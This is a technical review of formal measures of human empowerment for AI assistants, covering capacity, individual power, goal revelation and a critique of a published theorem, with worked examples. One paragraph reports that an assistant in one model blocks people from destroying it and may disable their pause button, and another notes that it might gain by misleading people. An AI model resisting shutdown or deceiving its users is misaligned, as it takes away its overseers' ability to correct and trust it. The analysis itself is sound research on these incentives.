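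The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 mainly for its symmetry. A person who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes scores log<sub>2</sub> $k$ bits, and if the outcome is completely random whatever they do, they score (1 − ζ) log<sub>2</sub> $k$. With ζ = 2, these scores are equally far from 0. The symmetry is elegant, but it is a weak reason to choose a number that affects how an assistant treats people.

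### How capacity and individual power compare

Individual power is at least as high as capacity when a perfectly rational person makes one choice, each outcome is a separate goal, and ζ is 1. The two are equal if each action always leads to the same outcome. If the fourth button opens its own door only half the time, and the third door otherwise, individual power is log<sub>2</sub> 3.5 ≈ 1.81 bits and capacity is 1.70 bits. For higher ζ, individual power is at least as high as a version of capacity that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since placed both measures in a longer chain of bounds.

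The inequality can fail once the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power but leave capacity unchanged. Heitzig and Potham conclude that capacity corresponds, in a sense, to fully rational actors, which is a more exact form of the ideal-user argument. The correspondence is loose because a rational person with a goal takes whichever action serves it best, while the distribution that achieves capacity spreads its probability over many actions. That distribution doesn't describe how anyone pursues a goal, and Heitzig and Potham remark that it has no real use. The ideal user is better understood as someone who might have any goal and could reach it on demand.

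### How many options to offer

If a person chooses without error, more options are never worse. Heitzig and Potham's model gives a different answer for someone who makes mistakes. An assistant offers $k$ options, each of which achieves a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational, and values the option they want at 1 and the others at 0. They pick the right one with probability

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

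Since $C$ is the same for every goal, individual power is

$$I = \log_2 \big(k\, C^{\zeta}\big) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta \log_2 \big(e^{\beta} + k - 1\big).$$

An extra option increases the first term but makes the right choice less likely, which increases the amount subtracted in the last. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $e^\beta + k - 1 = \zeta k$, so the best number of options is

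$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. In the last column of the table, the channel starts at the option the person intends to pick, so it includes their mistakes.

| Options | Right choice | Individual power | Capacity | Capacity from intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 | 1.45 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 | 1.28 |
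| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 | 9.97 | 0.06 |

Ordinary capacity keeps rising with the number of options, so an assistant that maximised it would offer as many as possible. Capacity from intention peaks at nine options and then falls. A measure can therefore discourage long menus without adding up goals, as long as it models the person's mistakes.

Nineteen options is still an odd recommendation, because the person would get what they wanted only about half the time. At the best menu size, the chance of a right choice is roughly 1 − 1/ζ unless β is small. With ζ = 2, it is therefore about a half even for people who choose very carefully, because their menus are longer. With β = 3, raising ζ to 3 would shorten the menu to nine or ten options, and raising it to 10 would shorten it to two, with the person choosing correctly 95% of the time. Few people would call a menu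 empowering if they chose wrongly from it about half the time, which suggests that ζ = 2 is too low for this purpose.

The result also applies only to a single flat list. If the assistant sorts 16 options into four groups of four, the chance of a right choice under the same model of the person rises from 57% to 71%, and individual power rises from 2.39 to 3.02 bits, while capacity stays at 4 bits. An assistant that maximises individual power therefore has a reason to organise a menu as well as shorten it.

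### Asking for confirmation

In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, but gives the wrong order some of the time. The assistant can require $k$ matching orders in a row before it acts, so it asks for confirmation $k - 1$ times. If the answers don't match, the person starts again. With an error rate ε, the person's capability for either goal is

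$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k \big(1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k\big)}.$$

The numerator is the chance of getting every order right, discounted for the time it takes, and the denominator accounts for starting again. With an error rate of 10% and $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, capability is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The assistant therefore asks once, which cuts the chance of doing the wrong thing from 10% to about 1%.

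The best number of confirmations rises with the error rate at first, then drops to zero as the error rate nears 50%. With the same $\gamma_h$, the assistant wouldn't ask at an error rate of 1%, would ask once at 10% and twice at 40%, and wouldn't ask at 49%, when the person's confirmation is hardly better than a guess. The model assumes the assistant cares only about the person's power at that moment. Heitzig and Potham expect a further reason to ask when an action is irreversible, because asking lets the person keep the choice for longer.

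According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximised ordinary capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, and one that used a discounted version would obey immediately. This is correct if the channel's input is the order the person gives. If the input is the order they meant to give, asking for confirmation once raises capacity from 0.53 to 0.90 bits, ignoring the delay. As with menus, the assistant asks because it has a model of the person's mistakes.

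The preference for keeping people's choices open also applies to decisions about the assistant itself. In most versions of another model, the assistant lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently remove its help. It may also prevent people from pausing it if it expects them to do so too often. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant running and 90 without it. The assistant then leaves the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at any step is below about 1 in 11.

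### Making commitments

People can plan better if they know how an assistant will respond. Suppose an assistant operates two doors and has decided that the left button will open the left door. Without labels, the person has to guess, so they open the door they want half the time and have an individual power of −1 bit. If the assistant labels the buttons and follows the labels, their individual power rises to 1 bit. Capacity is 1 bit in both cases, since the ideal user already knows the assistant's policy.

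Heitzig and Potham give a more general version for a perfectly rational person who is unsure what the assistant will do. Their proposition states that the assistant's best move is to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. The proof shows only that this commitment is at least as good as making none, not that it is the best one available.

For example, a person and an assistant want to move a sofa. The person can lift it alone or lift one end, and the assistant can steady it or take the other end. Lifting it alone works 60% of the time if the assistant steadies it, and 50% of the time if the assistant takes the other end and gets in the way. Lifting one end always works if the assistant takes the other, and never works if the assistant steadies the sofa. A person who thinks both kinds of help are equally likely will lift it alone, since that works 55% of the time on average and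 lifting one end works 50%. The assistant's best response is to steady it. Committing to this leaves the chance of success at 60%, but if the assistant commits to taking the other end, the person will lift one end and the chance rises to 100%. The assistant therefore has an incentive to make commitments, and the most useful one may be to do something it would not otherwise do.

The 2025 version models the person as expecting the assistant to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. It could have side effects, because the assistant uses the same model for its other decisions and would underestimate people who already trust it.

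A commitment also helps only if the person understands it, and nobody can take in every detail of a complicated policy. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider an assistant with a few buttons, each of which commits it to one policy. To choose the policies, the assistant starts with a few random goals and finds the best policy for each. It then assigns every other possible goal to the policy that serves it best, finds the best policy for each resulting group of goals, and repeats these two steps. The person gets a short list of things the assistant can reliably do, chosen to cover as many of their possible goals as a list of that length allows. In this case, the assistant informs the person because it models their beliefs, but Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it might sometimes gain by giving people false expectations of one another.

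## How possible influence, revealed goals and attained goals are related

Heitzig and Potham proved their comparison of individual power with capacity only for a single choice by a perfectly rational person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the comparison to several steps and to people who make mistakes. They connect the two measures through goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the sequence of states that follows.

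Suppose an observer watches the four-door panel without knowing which door the person wants, and considers all four equally likely. If the person always opens the door they want, the observer learns the goal, so goal revelation is 2 bits. If the person presses the first button regardless of which door they want, the observer learns nothing about the goal, so goal revelation is 0.

The main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

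$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, $A$ their sequence of actions and $\xi$ (xi) the sequence of states. Goal revelation $I(G;\xi)$ is at least the floor $B$, which is calculated from individual power, and at most the directed information $I(A \to \xi)$. Directed information measures the influence of the person's behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have, and is at most the capacity $\mathcal{E}$.

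### Goals, priors and directed information

The theorem covers a window of $T$ steps. The person has one of $N$ goals, keeps it for the whole window and follows a goal-conditioned policy. The assistant doesn't know the goal, and its policy depends only on the current state. An observer sees every state and starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before the window begins. The prior can express the observer's ignorance or, if data are available, how often people hold each goal. Individual power doesn't need a prior, because it depends on how well the person would do with each goal in turn.

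The floor also assumes that all goals are equally likely, that none is attained at the start, and that no sequence of states attains more than one. People's goals often overlap, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest counting only the first target a person reaches. If the kitchen and the garden are both targets, and the way to the garden leads through the kitchen, someone who walks to the garden counts as having failed. The floor is still valid, but it is lower than it could be.

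The capacity in the chain is the closed-loop form, which is summed over the whole window and includes every state in it. It is at least as large as the original open-loop measure, which includes only the final state.

Ordinary mutual information would be the wrong way to measure influence over several steps, because people react to what they see. Suppose a screen shows ten random coin flips, and after each flip the person presses a button to match it. The mutual information between the presses and the flips is 10 bits, since each press repeats a flip. But the presses have no effect on the coin. Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, avoids this error:

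$$I(A \to \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t}; S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Each term is the number of bits that the person's actions up to step $t$ carry about the next state $S_t$, beyond what the earlier states provide. In the coin example every term is 0. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) use essentially this example in *Directed Information* to illustrate Massey's conservation law, which states that mutual information is the sum of the directed information in each direction. Here that is 0 bits from presses to flips plus 10 bits from flips to presses.

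### Why the inequalities hold

The upper inequality follows from the definition of capacity as the largest directed information that any way of choosing actions could produce. The person's behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have, is one way of choosing actions, so the directed information it produces can't exceed the capacity. The maximum has to exclude policies that use information from the future. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* points out that an unrestricted distribution of actions given states would let an action depend on states that haven't happened yet.

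The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Once an observer knows the earlier states and the actions, learning the goal wouldn't help them predict the next state. The goal and the actions together therefore carry exactly as many bits about the states as the actions alone. These bits can also be counted in another order, starting with those the goal carries and then adding those the actions carry once the goal is known:

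$$I(A \to \xi) = I(G;\xi) + I(A \to \xi \mid G)$$

The last term can't be negative, so goal revelation is at most directed information.

A shorter proof, in which information can only shrink as it passes from goal to actions to states, works only if the states reveal nothing more about the goal once the actions are known. Suppose a person hopes for heads or tails, watches a coin land, and presses a green button if they are pleased and a red one if they aren't. The coin alone reveals nothing about what they hoped for, but the coin and the button's colour together reveal it completely. Directed information is needed because of reactions like this.

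The lower inequality uses a guessing argument:

1. The observer watches the states and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the states attain. If they attain none, the observer names some fixed goal.
2. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. The average success rate is at least $2^{I_h}/N$, where $I_h$ is individual power, because discounting and the exponent ζ can only lower each goal's term in the sum.
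3. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain the observer can still be. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it in terms of two questions. One is whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, the other is which of the remaining $N - 1$ goals was the true one.
4. An observer who has seen all the states is at most as uncertain as one who remembers only the guess. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the original $\log_2 N$ bits gives the floor.

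The formula is

$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2 (N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h}}{N},$$

where $e$ is the highest possible error rate of the guesses and $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $e$. If $e$ is higher than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is 0.

For someone who presses the wrong button 10% of the time on the four-door panel, individual power with ζ = 2 is 1.70 bits. This gives $e$ = 0.19 and a floor of 1.00 bit on goal revelation, which is actually 1.37 bits. With ζ = 1 the floor would also be 1.37 bits, because Fano's inequality is exact when mistakes are spread evenly over the other goals.

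The floor rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when the person can attain every goal with certainty. An assistant that maximises individual power therefore maximises a guaranteed minimum of goal revelation, but not necessarily goal revelation itself. Suppose one person has two working buttons and two dead ones, so they can open two of the four doors with certainty and can never open the other two. A second person opens the door they want half the time and each of the three wrong doors one time in six. With ζ = 1, both have an individual power of 1 bit and therefore the same floor of 0.21 bits. The first person's goal revelation is 1.5 bits, while the second person's is 0.21 bits, equal to the floor.

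Individual power can't replace the lower bound in the chain, because it can exceed capacity in the case Heitzig and Potham covered, as it did with the half-faulty fourth button.

### How a predictable person regains their influence

The expert who always wants the first door, and never slips, had an effective empowerment of 0 bits. But an observer who thinks the expert is equally likely to want any of the four doors, and expects them to press the matching button, assigns the expert 2 bits of directed information. The expert and the panel are the same in both cases, but this observer doesn't know the expert's goal at the start.

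How much influence reappears depends on the observer's prior. If the observer is 90% sure the expert wants the first door, and divides the rest equally among the others, directed information is 0.63 bits. At 99% it is 0.10 bits, and at 100% it is 0 again.

The expert's influence also depends on which goals the designers list. If they list only the first two doors, it can be at most 1 bit. And if the observer's model learned only from the expert's past presses, it might predict the first button whatever the goal, and the expert's calculated influence would then be zero.

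More generally, directed information equals goal revelation for anyone whose actions are fully determined by their goal and the states so far. Such a person's influence therefore can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, however long the window is. If they are walking to one of four rooms, only the steps that reveal which room add to the total.

Pursuing a goal conflicts with maximising directed information when the observer already knows the goal, or when the environment allows more distinguishable outcomes than the person has goals. But the expert on the four-door panel does both at once for an observer who considers the doors equally likely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that the two are opposite activities, because maximising directed information requires randomness and pursuing a goal doesn't, which is a little too strong.

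### Two gaps between capacity and goal revelation

Capacity can exceed goal revelation for two reasons:

$$\mathcal{E} - I(G;\xi) = \underbrace{\mathcal{E} - I(A \to \xi)}_{\text{unused capacity}} + \underbrace{I(A \to \xi \mid G)}_{\text{unexplained variation}}$$

Unused capacity is influence the person could exert but doesn't use in pursuing any of the listed goals. Unexplained variation is influence from actions that still vary once the observer knows the goal, for example because the person makes mistakes or experiments.

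The table applies the chain to the working four-door panel, with four equally likely goals and ζ = 2. All figures are in bits.

| Person | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Capacity | Unused capacity | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the door they want | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slips 10% of the time | 1.00 | 1.37 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Presses the first button whatever they want | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
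| Presses at random whatever they want | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The unexplained variation in the second row, 0.63 bits, is the same quantity as the effective empowerment of a person who always wants the first door but slips 10% of the time. An observer who already knows the person's goal learns only about the slips, while one who doesn't also learns 1.37 bits about what the person wants.

A person can act well and still leave capacity unused. Someone with four goals needs at most 2 bits of influence to pursue them. A panel with a thousand buttons and a thousand doors has a capacity of about 10 bits, so this person would leave about 8 unused. An assistant that maximises capacity is still rewarded for those 8 bits.

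Which actions count as unexplained also depends on the list of goals. If a person sometimes opens a window for fresh air, and the designers haven't listed fresh air as a goal, this deliberate and useful action looks the same as a slip.

There are also two reasons the observer may fail to learn the goal. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing, or different behaviours may produce the same states, which they call ambiguity. The person who always presses the first button leaves the observer with 2 bits of uncertainty, all from aliasing. The person who slips leaves 0.63 bits, all from ambiguity. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, goal revelation is at most 1 bit, however skilled the person is.

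### Nine bits of useless control

In one of the paper's examples, capacity is higher when the assistant makes every goal unattainable. A person stands in a central hall with four rooms around it and a board of seven toggles. Each possible goal is to enter one of the rooms. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one toggle or wait. Once in a room, the person stays there. The assistant either makes the toggles work and blocks the rooms, or opens the rooms and freezes the toggles.

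With the toggles working, each step has eight distinguishable results, because the person can flip one of the seven toggles or leave them all as they are. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, so capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 512 = 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall throughout. This gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, so capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

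| Assistant | Capacity | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the toggles work | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Opens the rooms | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

An assistant that maximises capacity therefore chooses the toggles. The person tries to enter the room they want, nothing happens, and all 9 bits go unused. With the rooms open, they walk straight into the right room. Only 1.70 bits go unused, and these come from being able to choose when to go. With $m$ toggles, capacity is $T \log_2(m+1)$ for the board and $\log_2(NT+1)$ for the rooms. The board has the higher capacity if there are at least $N + 1$ toggles, and its advantage grows without limit with the number of toggles or steps.

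The result also holds if only the final state counts, as in the original definition. The person can leave the board in any of 64 patterns after three steps, which gives 6 bits. With the rooms open, there are five possible final positions, which give 2.32 bits. Using the board to signal which room they want wouldn't help the person much, because the signal could reveal at most 2 bits about the goal and wouldn't open the room.

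If the person keeps trying to enter the room they want, directed information is 0 bits with the toggles working and 2 bits with the rooms open, so it favours the right assistant here. But someone who found the rooms blocked might start playing with the toggles. If they flipped toggles at random from the start, directed information would be 9 bits, and it too would favour the board.

The strongest defence of capacity is that the board is useless only because none of the goals involves it. If every pattern of toggles were also a possible goal, individual power would favour the board too, since the person could create 63 new patterns but enter only four rooms. The example therefore shows that a goal-based measure can exclude useless control if the designers list sensible goals, while capacity counts everything the person could distinguishably affect. It doesn't show that a goal-based measure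 will always choose better. The assistant in the example must also choose between the rooms and the board, but many real assistants could make both available, and a capacity-maximising assistant would then have no reason to block the rooms.

### When the controls do the wrong thing

Goal revelation doesn't distinguish success from failure either. In another example, a person pursues one of two equally likely goals and attains it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they end in a failure that looks the same for both goals. The observer learns the goal when the person succeeds and learns nothing when they fail, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor calculated from the success rate alone is only 0.53 bits, because with the same success rate, failures could look like success at the other goal.

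Suppose someone swaps the controls, but the person keeps using them as before. When they pursue the first goal they get the second, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much from the outcome as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the success rate falls from 90% to 0, and the floor falls to 0 with it.

This works for any number of goals, because mutual information doesn't depend on which label belongs to which outcome. Goal revelation alone therefore can't guarantee that people attain any of their goals. If an assistant rewires the four-door panel so that each button opens the next door along, someone who slips 10% of the time still has goal revelation of 1.37 bits, and directed information and capacity stay at 2 bits. But their success rate falls from 90% to 3.3%, because they now get the door they want only when they slip and press the button before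 it. Of the measures in the chain, only the floor changes, because individual power depends on whether the person gets what they wanted.

In practice, people would soon notice the swap and learn the new controls, and their success rate would return to 90%. The example holds their policy fixed, so it describes the period before they learn, or controls that change too often to learn.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that allows goals to overlap. It uses two quantities that somebody could estimate from records of people using a system. One is the success rate $p$, the proportion of windows in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is the chance rate $q$, the average proportion of listed goals that a window attains, whether or not the person was pursuing them. Goal revelation is then at least

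$$p \log_2 \frac{1}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-q} - h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no question.

When people attain their own goals no more often than any other goal on the list, $p$ equals $q$ and this floor is 0. For the person who slips on the working four-door panel, $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.25, so the floor is 1.37 bits, which exactly equals goal revelation.

A high floor doesn't necessarily mean that people are getting what they want. In the example with two goals, $q$ is 0.45 whether or not the controls are swapped. The floor is 0.65 bits when the controls work and 0.86 when they are swapped, because never getting what one wants is further from chance than getting it 90% of the time. Anyone using the formula to monitor a system would therefore also have to check that $p$ is greater than $q$, which requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing.

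### Fifty thousand random states

The toggle board and the swapped controls are extreme cases. To compare the measures in more ordinary conditions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted. The researchers calculated individual power with ζ = 1.

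The chain held in all 50,000 states. Mean capacity was 0.585 bits, and mean goal revelation was 0.497 bits, or 85% of mean capacity. The mean floor was 0.274 bits, about 55% of mean goal revelation. Mean individual power was 1.228 bits, more than twice mean capacity, which confirms that individual power doesn't belong at the bottom of the chain.

The person's goal fully determined their actions, so there was no unexplained variation, and the whole gap between capacity and goal revelation was unused capacity. An observer who considered the five goals equally likely started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. On average, 1.687 bits remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and another 0.138 bits remained because two or more goals had the same best action, which happened in about a third of the states.

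A measure affects an assistant's choices mainly through how it ranks the available states. The next table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between measures within each environment, averaged over all 1,000 environments. A value of 1 means that two measures put all 50 states in the same order, and 0 means that they order half the pairs of states the same way. Because the floor always rises with individual power here, the results for the floor also apply to individual power.

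| Measures | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Capacity and floor | 0.581 | 79% | not reported |

Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the agreement on the best state is stronger than it sounds when Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as close to a coin flip. The disagreements were also mostly minor. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and was in the top tenth in 88% of environments. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for capacity.

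The correlations were weaker in larger environments. The rank correlation between capacity and goal revelation fell from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The correlation between goal revelation and the floor fell from 0.693 to 0.556. Real environments have far more actions and outcomes than these. The correlations were higher, at 0.809 and 0.715, when each action usually led to one particular outcome.

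Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design also favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so no state could offer useless control like the toggle board's. The person also knew which action was most likely to produce each outcome, so no state had swapped controls. Adding either feature could eliminate the corresponding agreement. The simulated people made no mistakes and chose only once, so the results don't show how the measures would rank states for people who make mistakes or need several steps to get what they want.

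## What measures based on actual behaviour assume, and the return of the reward-inference problem

Whether effective empowerment needs a theory of how rational people are depends on what it is used for. Measuring a person's influence under the present assistant requires only observation. Predicting it under a different assistant requires a model of how the person would respond. Treating influence as a benefit to the person requires assuming a link between what they do and what they want, as inverse reinforcement learning also must.

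### Measuring influence and predicting it

Suppose an observer records a thousand presses on the four-door panel and finds 900 on the first button and about 33 on each of the others. The observer can calculate an effective empowerment of 0.63 bits without knowing whether the rare presses were slips. But the calculation assumes that the state includes whatever the person reacts to. If people carry umbrellas when the forecast is for rain, and the state leaves out the forecast, then carrying an umbrella will predict wet streets, and the calculated empowerment will include an influence over the weather that people don't have.

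It is harder to predict how a change will affect a person's effective empowerment. Suppose the fourth button is broken and opens the third door, and an assistant is considering repairing it. If the person's habits stay the same after the repair, their effective empowerment will rise from 0.56 to 0.63 bits. But they may have avoided the button because it was broken. If they start pressing the first button 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, their effective empowerment will rise to 1.36 bits. Their earlier presses are consistent with both possibilities.

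ESR, the method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, deals with this by changing the assistant, watching what the person does and estimating again. Myers and colleagues list this trial and error as a limitation. It is harmless with simulated blocks but riskier in somebody's home, and a short trial won't detect a change in the person's behaviour that takes months to develop.

A model of the person could replace some of the trials. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers the details from a person's actions. A model like this might predict that a reminder will change what a forgetful person does, which a simple count of past actions can't. The model assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) drops that kind of assumption for AI agents.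 It gives a set of actions that an agent might take in changed conditions when its beliefs about the world are uncertain, which may be enough to rule out some bad outcomes.

### A theorem linking influence to reward

Even a perfect prediction of someone's influence wouldn't show that the influence was good for them. Myers and colleagues address this with Theorem 3.1, which they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward:

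$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is effective empowerment in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), $e$ is about 2.718, and $J$ is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem has four conditions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational with coefficient β, and takes the assistant's behaviour into account.
- Every way of dividing one unit of reward among the states is equally likely, and $J$ is an average over all of them.
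- For some pair of policies, every state can follow from the starting state. The paper calls this ergodicity.
- The horizon is very long, meaning that γ is close enough to 1.

The paper's formula also subtracts a constant from each reward. This doesn't affect anyone's choices, but it would make $J$ negative at long horizons, so the constant is best ignored.

ESR doesn't use the assumption of Boltzmann rationality to choose actions, so a person who violates that assumption won't lead the assistant to infer a wrong goal. But for such a person, the theorem gives no reason to think the assistant is helping.

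The assumption about rewards is also strong, since it implies that a person is no more likely to want to be in a warm kitchen than in a locked cupboard. Myers and colleagues say the argument can work for other distributions, with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want, but calculating it would require knowing what people generally want.

With an effective empowerment of 1 nat, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least $e/5 \approx 0.54$ if β is 5, but only $e/10 \approx 0.27$ if β is 10. The guarantee is weaker for the more reliable person because they respond to small differences in reward, so their actions can carry a lot of information when little reward is at stake. Raising effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum, but not necessarily the reward. With β = 10, the inequality allows one assistant to give people 1 nat and an average reward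 of 0.5, and another to give them 1.2 nats and an average reward of only 0.35.

These guarantees are suspiciously high. If every division of the reward is equally likely, the best of $n$ states holds an average share of $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)/n$, and the best anyone can do is stay there. This share is 0.52 with four states and 0.09 with fifty. An average reward of 0.54 is therefore possible only with three states or fewer, and 0.27 only with eleven or fewer. With more states than that, the theorem would imply that people with these values of β can never have an effective empowerment of 1 nat.

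### Following the proof

The proof goes from influence over states to information about the reward, and from there to the reward itself:

1. It adds up the information from single actions, to get the information that a whole sequence of actions carries about a distant later state.
2. Lemma B.1 replaces that later state with the person's reward function.
3. Lemma B.2 limits how far a Boltzmann-rational choice can be from a random one.
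4. Lemma B.3 uses this limit to bound the information about the reward by the square of the reward the person earns.

The addition fails because effective empowerment accounts for the states a person passes through, while the total for the sequence does not. On the two-button panel with random wiring, a press carries 1 bit about which door opens if the observer can see the lamp, and 0 bits otherwise. The sum can therefore exceed the total that is supposed to bound it. Applying the later steps to one action at a time could probably fix this.

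Lemma B.1 contains the main idea. Suppose someone can always undo what they have done. After a very long time, their position no longer depends on which way they turned this morning, but it does depend on what they want (their reward), because they keep heading for the things they like. An observer who already knows the reward can't predict the distant future any better by also knowing this morning's action. The action therefore carries at most as much information about the distant future as it does about the reward. In the limit, an action's influence counts only to the extent that the action reveals what the person wants, which is close to goal revelation.

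The ergodicity condition requires only that every state can be reached from the start, so it allows choices that people can't undo. Suppose the first door someone opens on the four-door panel stays open for good and the others stay shut. Every state is reachable, but the first press determines the distant future. A person with β = 1 has an effective empowerment of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, because each door is equally likely to open when averaged over what the person might want. The theorem then implies an average reward of at least 3.2, but the maximum reward is 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

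If every choice can be undone, Lemma B.1 is sound but guarantees little. The paper scales the rewards by 1 − γ to keep the total below 1. As γ approaches 1, any single choice makes almost no difference to the total, so a Boltzmann-rational person chooses almost at random and their actions reveal almost nothing about the reward. If each press shuts the previous door, someone who presses at random has a total effective empowerment of about 0.2 bits with γ = 0.9 and 0.02 bits with γ = 0.99, and it keeps falling towards zero as γ approaches 1. Raising β would make the person's choices depend more on the reward, but it would also weaken the bound.

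Lemma B.2 gives a correct lower bound of $\log k - (\beta/e)^2$ nats on the entropy of a Boltzmann-rational choice among $k$ options worth between 0 and 1. But its proof assumes that entropy is lowest when one option is worth 1 and the rest 0, which isn't always true. For small $\beta$ and many options, entropy is lower when half of them are worth 1. A different argument gives a slightly stronger bound. The gap between $\log k$ and the entropy grows with $\beta$ at a rate of $\beta$ times the variance of the options' values. This variance is at most 1/4, so the gap is at most $\beta^2/8$.

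Lemma B.3 wrongly gives the maximum entropy of a sequence of $K+1$ actions as $\log(K|\mathcal{A}|)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. There are $|\mathcal{A}|^{K+1}$ possible sequences, so the maximum is $(K+1)\log|\mathcal{A}|$. For ten presses on a four-button panel, the paper's formula gives 5.2 bits instead of 20. With the correct maximum, the limit from Lemma B.2 applies to each action separately, so the limit for a sequence grows with its length.

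The other error is more serious. The proof bounds the information by $(\beta/e)^2$, then multiplies this bound by the square of the person's advantage over random choice. The advantage is at most 1, so this step makes the bound smaller, and the proof doesn't justify it. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the better one, and β is 1. The person chooses correctly 73% of the time, so their choice carries 0.111 nats about the reward. The lemma allows at most $(0.73/e)^2 \approx 0.072$. The lemma also fails for rewards that meet the paper's assumption. With four lasting outcomes and β = 1, the information is about 0.021 nats, but the lemma's limit is about 0.011.

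The last step is also invalid, because its comparison of limits as γ approaches 1 doesn't establish that the inequality holds for every γ close enough to 1.

A weaker statement does hold for a single choice. The information the choice carries about the reward is at most β times the person's advantage over choosing at random. If a choice carries 1 nat, it must be worth at least 0.2 more than a random one when β is 5, and 0.1 more when β is 10. This bound does not require a long horizon or a particular distribution of rewards. But it covers only information about the reward, whereas effective empowerment also counts slips and experiments.

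Because of these errors, the theorem can't be used to argue that more effective empowerment leads to more reward. ESR may still be helpful, since its results in the block and cooking games don't depend on the theorem. Even the weaker statement depends on the assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them. If β were −1 in the example with two actions, the person would choose the worse action 73% of the time. Their choice would still carry 0.111 nats of information about the reward, but they would earn 0.27 on average instead of 0.73.

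### Opposite rewards, opposite planners

Observing behaviour can't rule out a negative β, though nobody seriously thinks that people have one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

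For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. If a person always presses the first button, an observer can explain this in at least three ways:

- The person wants nothing, and would press the first button whatever the reward.
- Each press of the first button earns a reward, and the person chooses perfectly.
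- Each press of the first button costs the person something, and they always choose the worst action.

More observation doesn't help, because if a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain someone's behaviour, the opposite planner with the reward $-R$ makes the same prediction in every environment. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs to the program. The three explanations above are also about as short as any explanation can be, because each needs little more than the policy.

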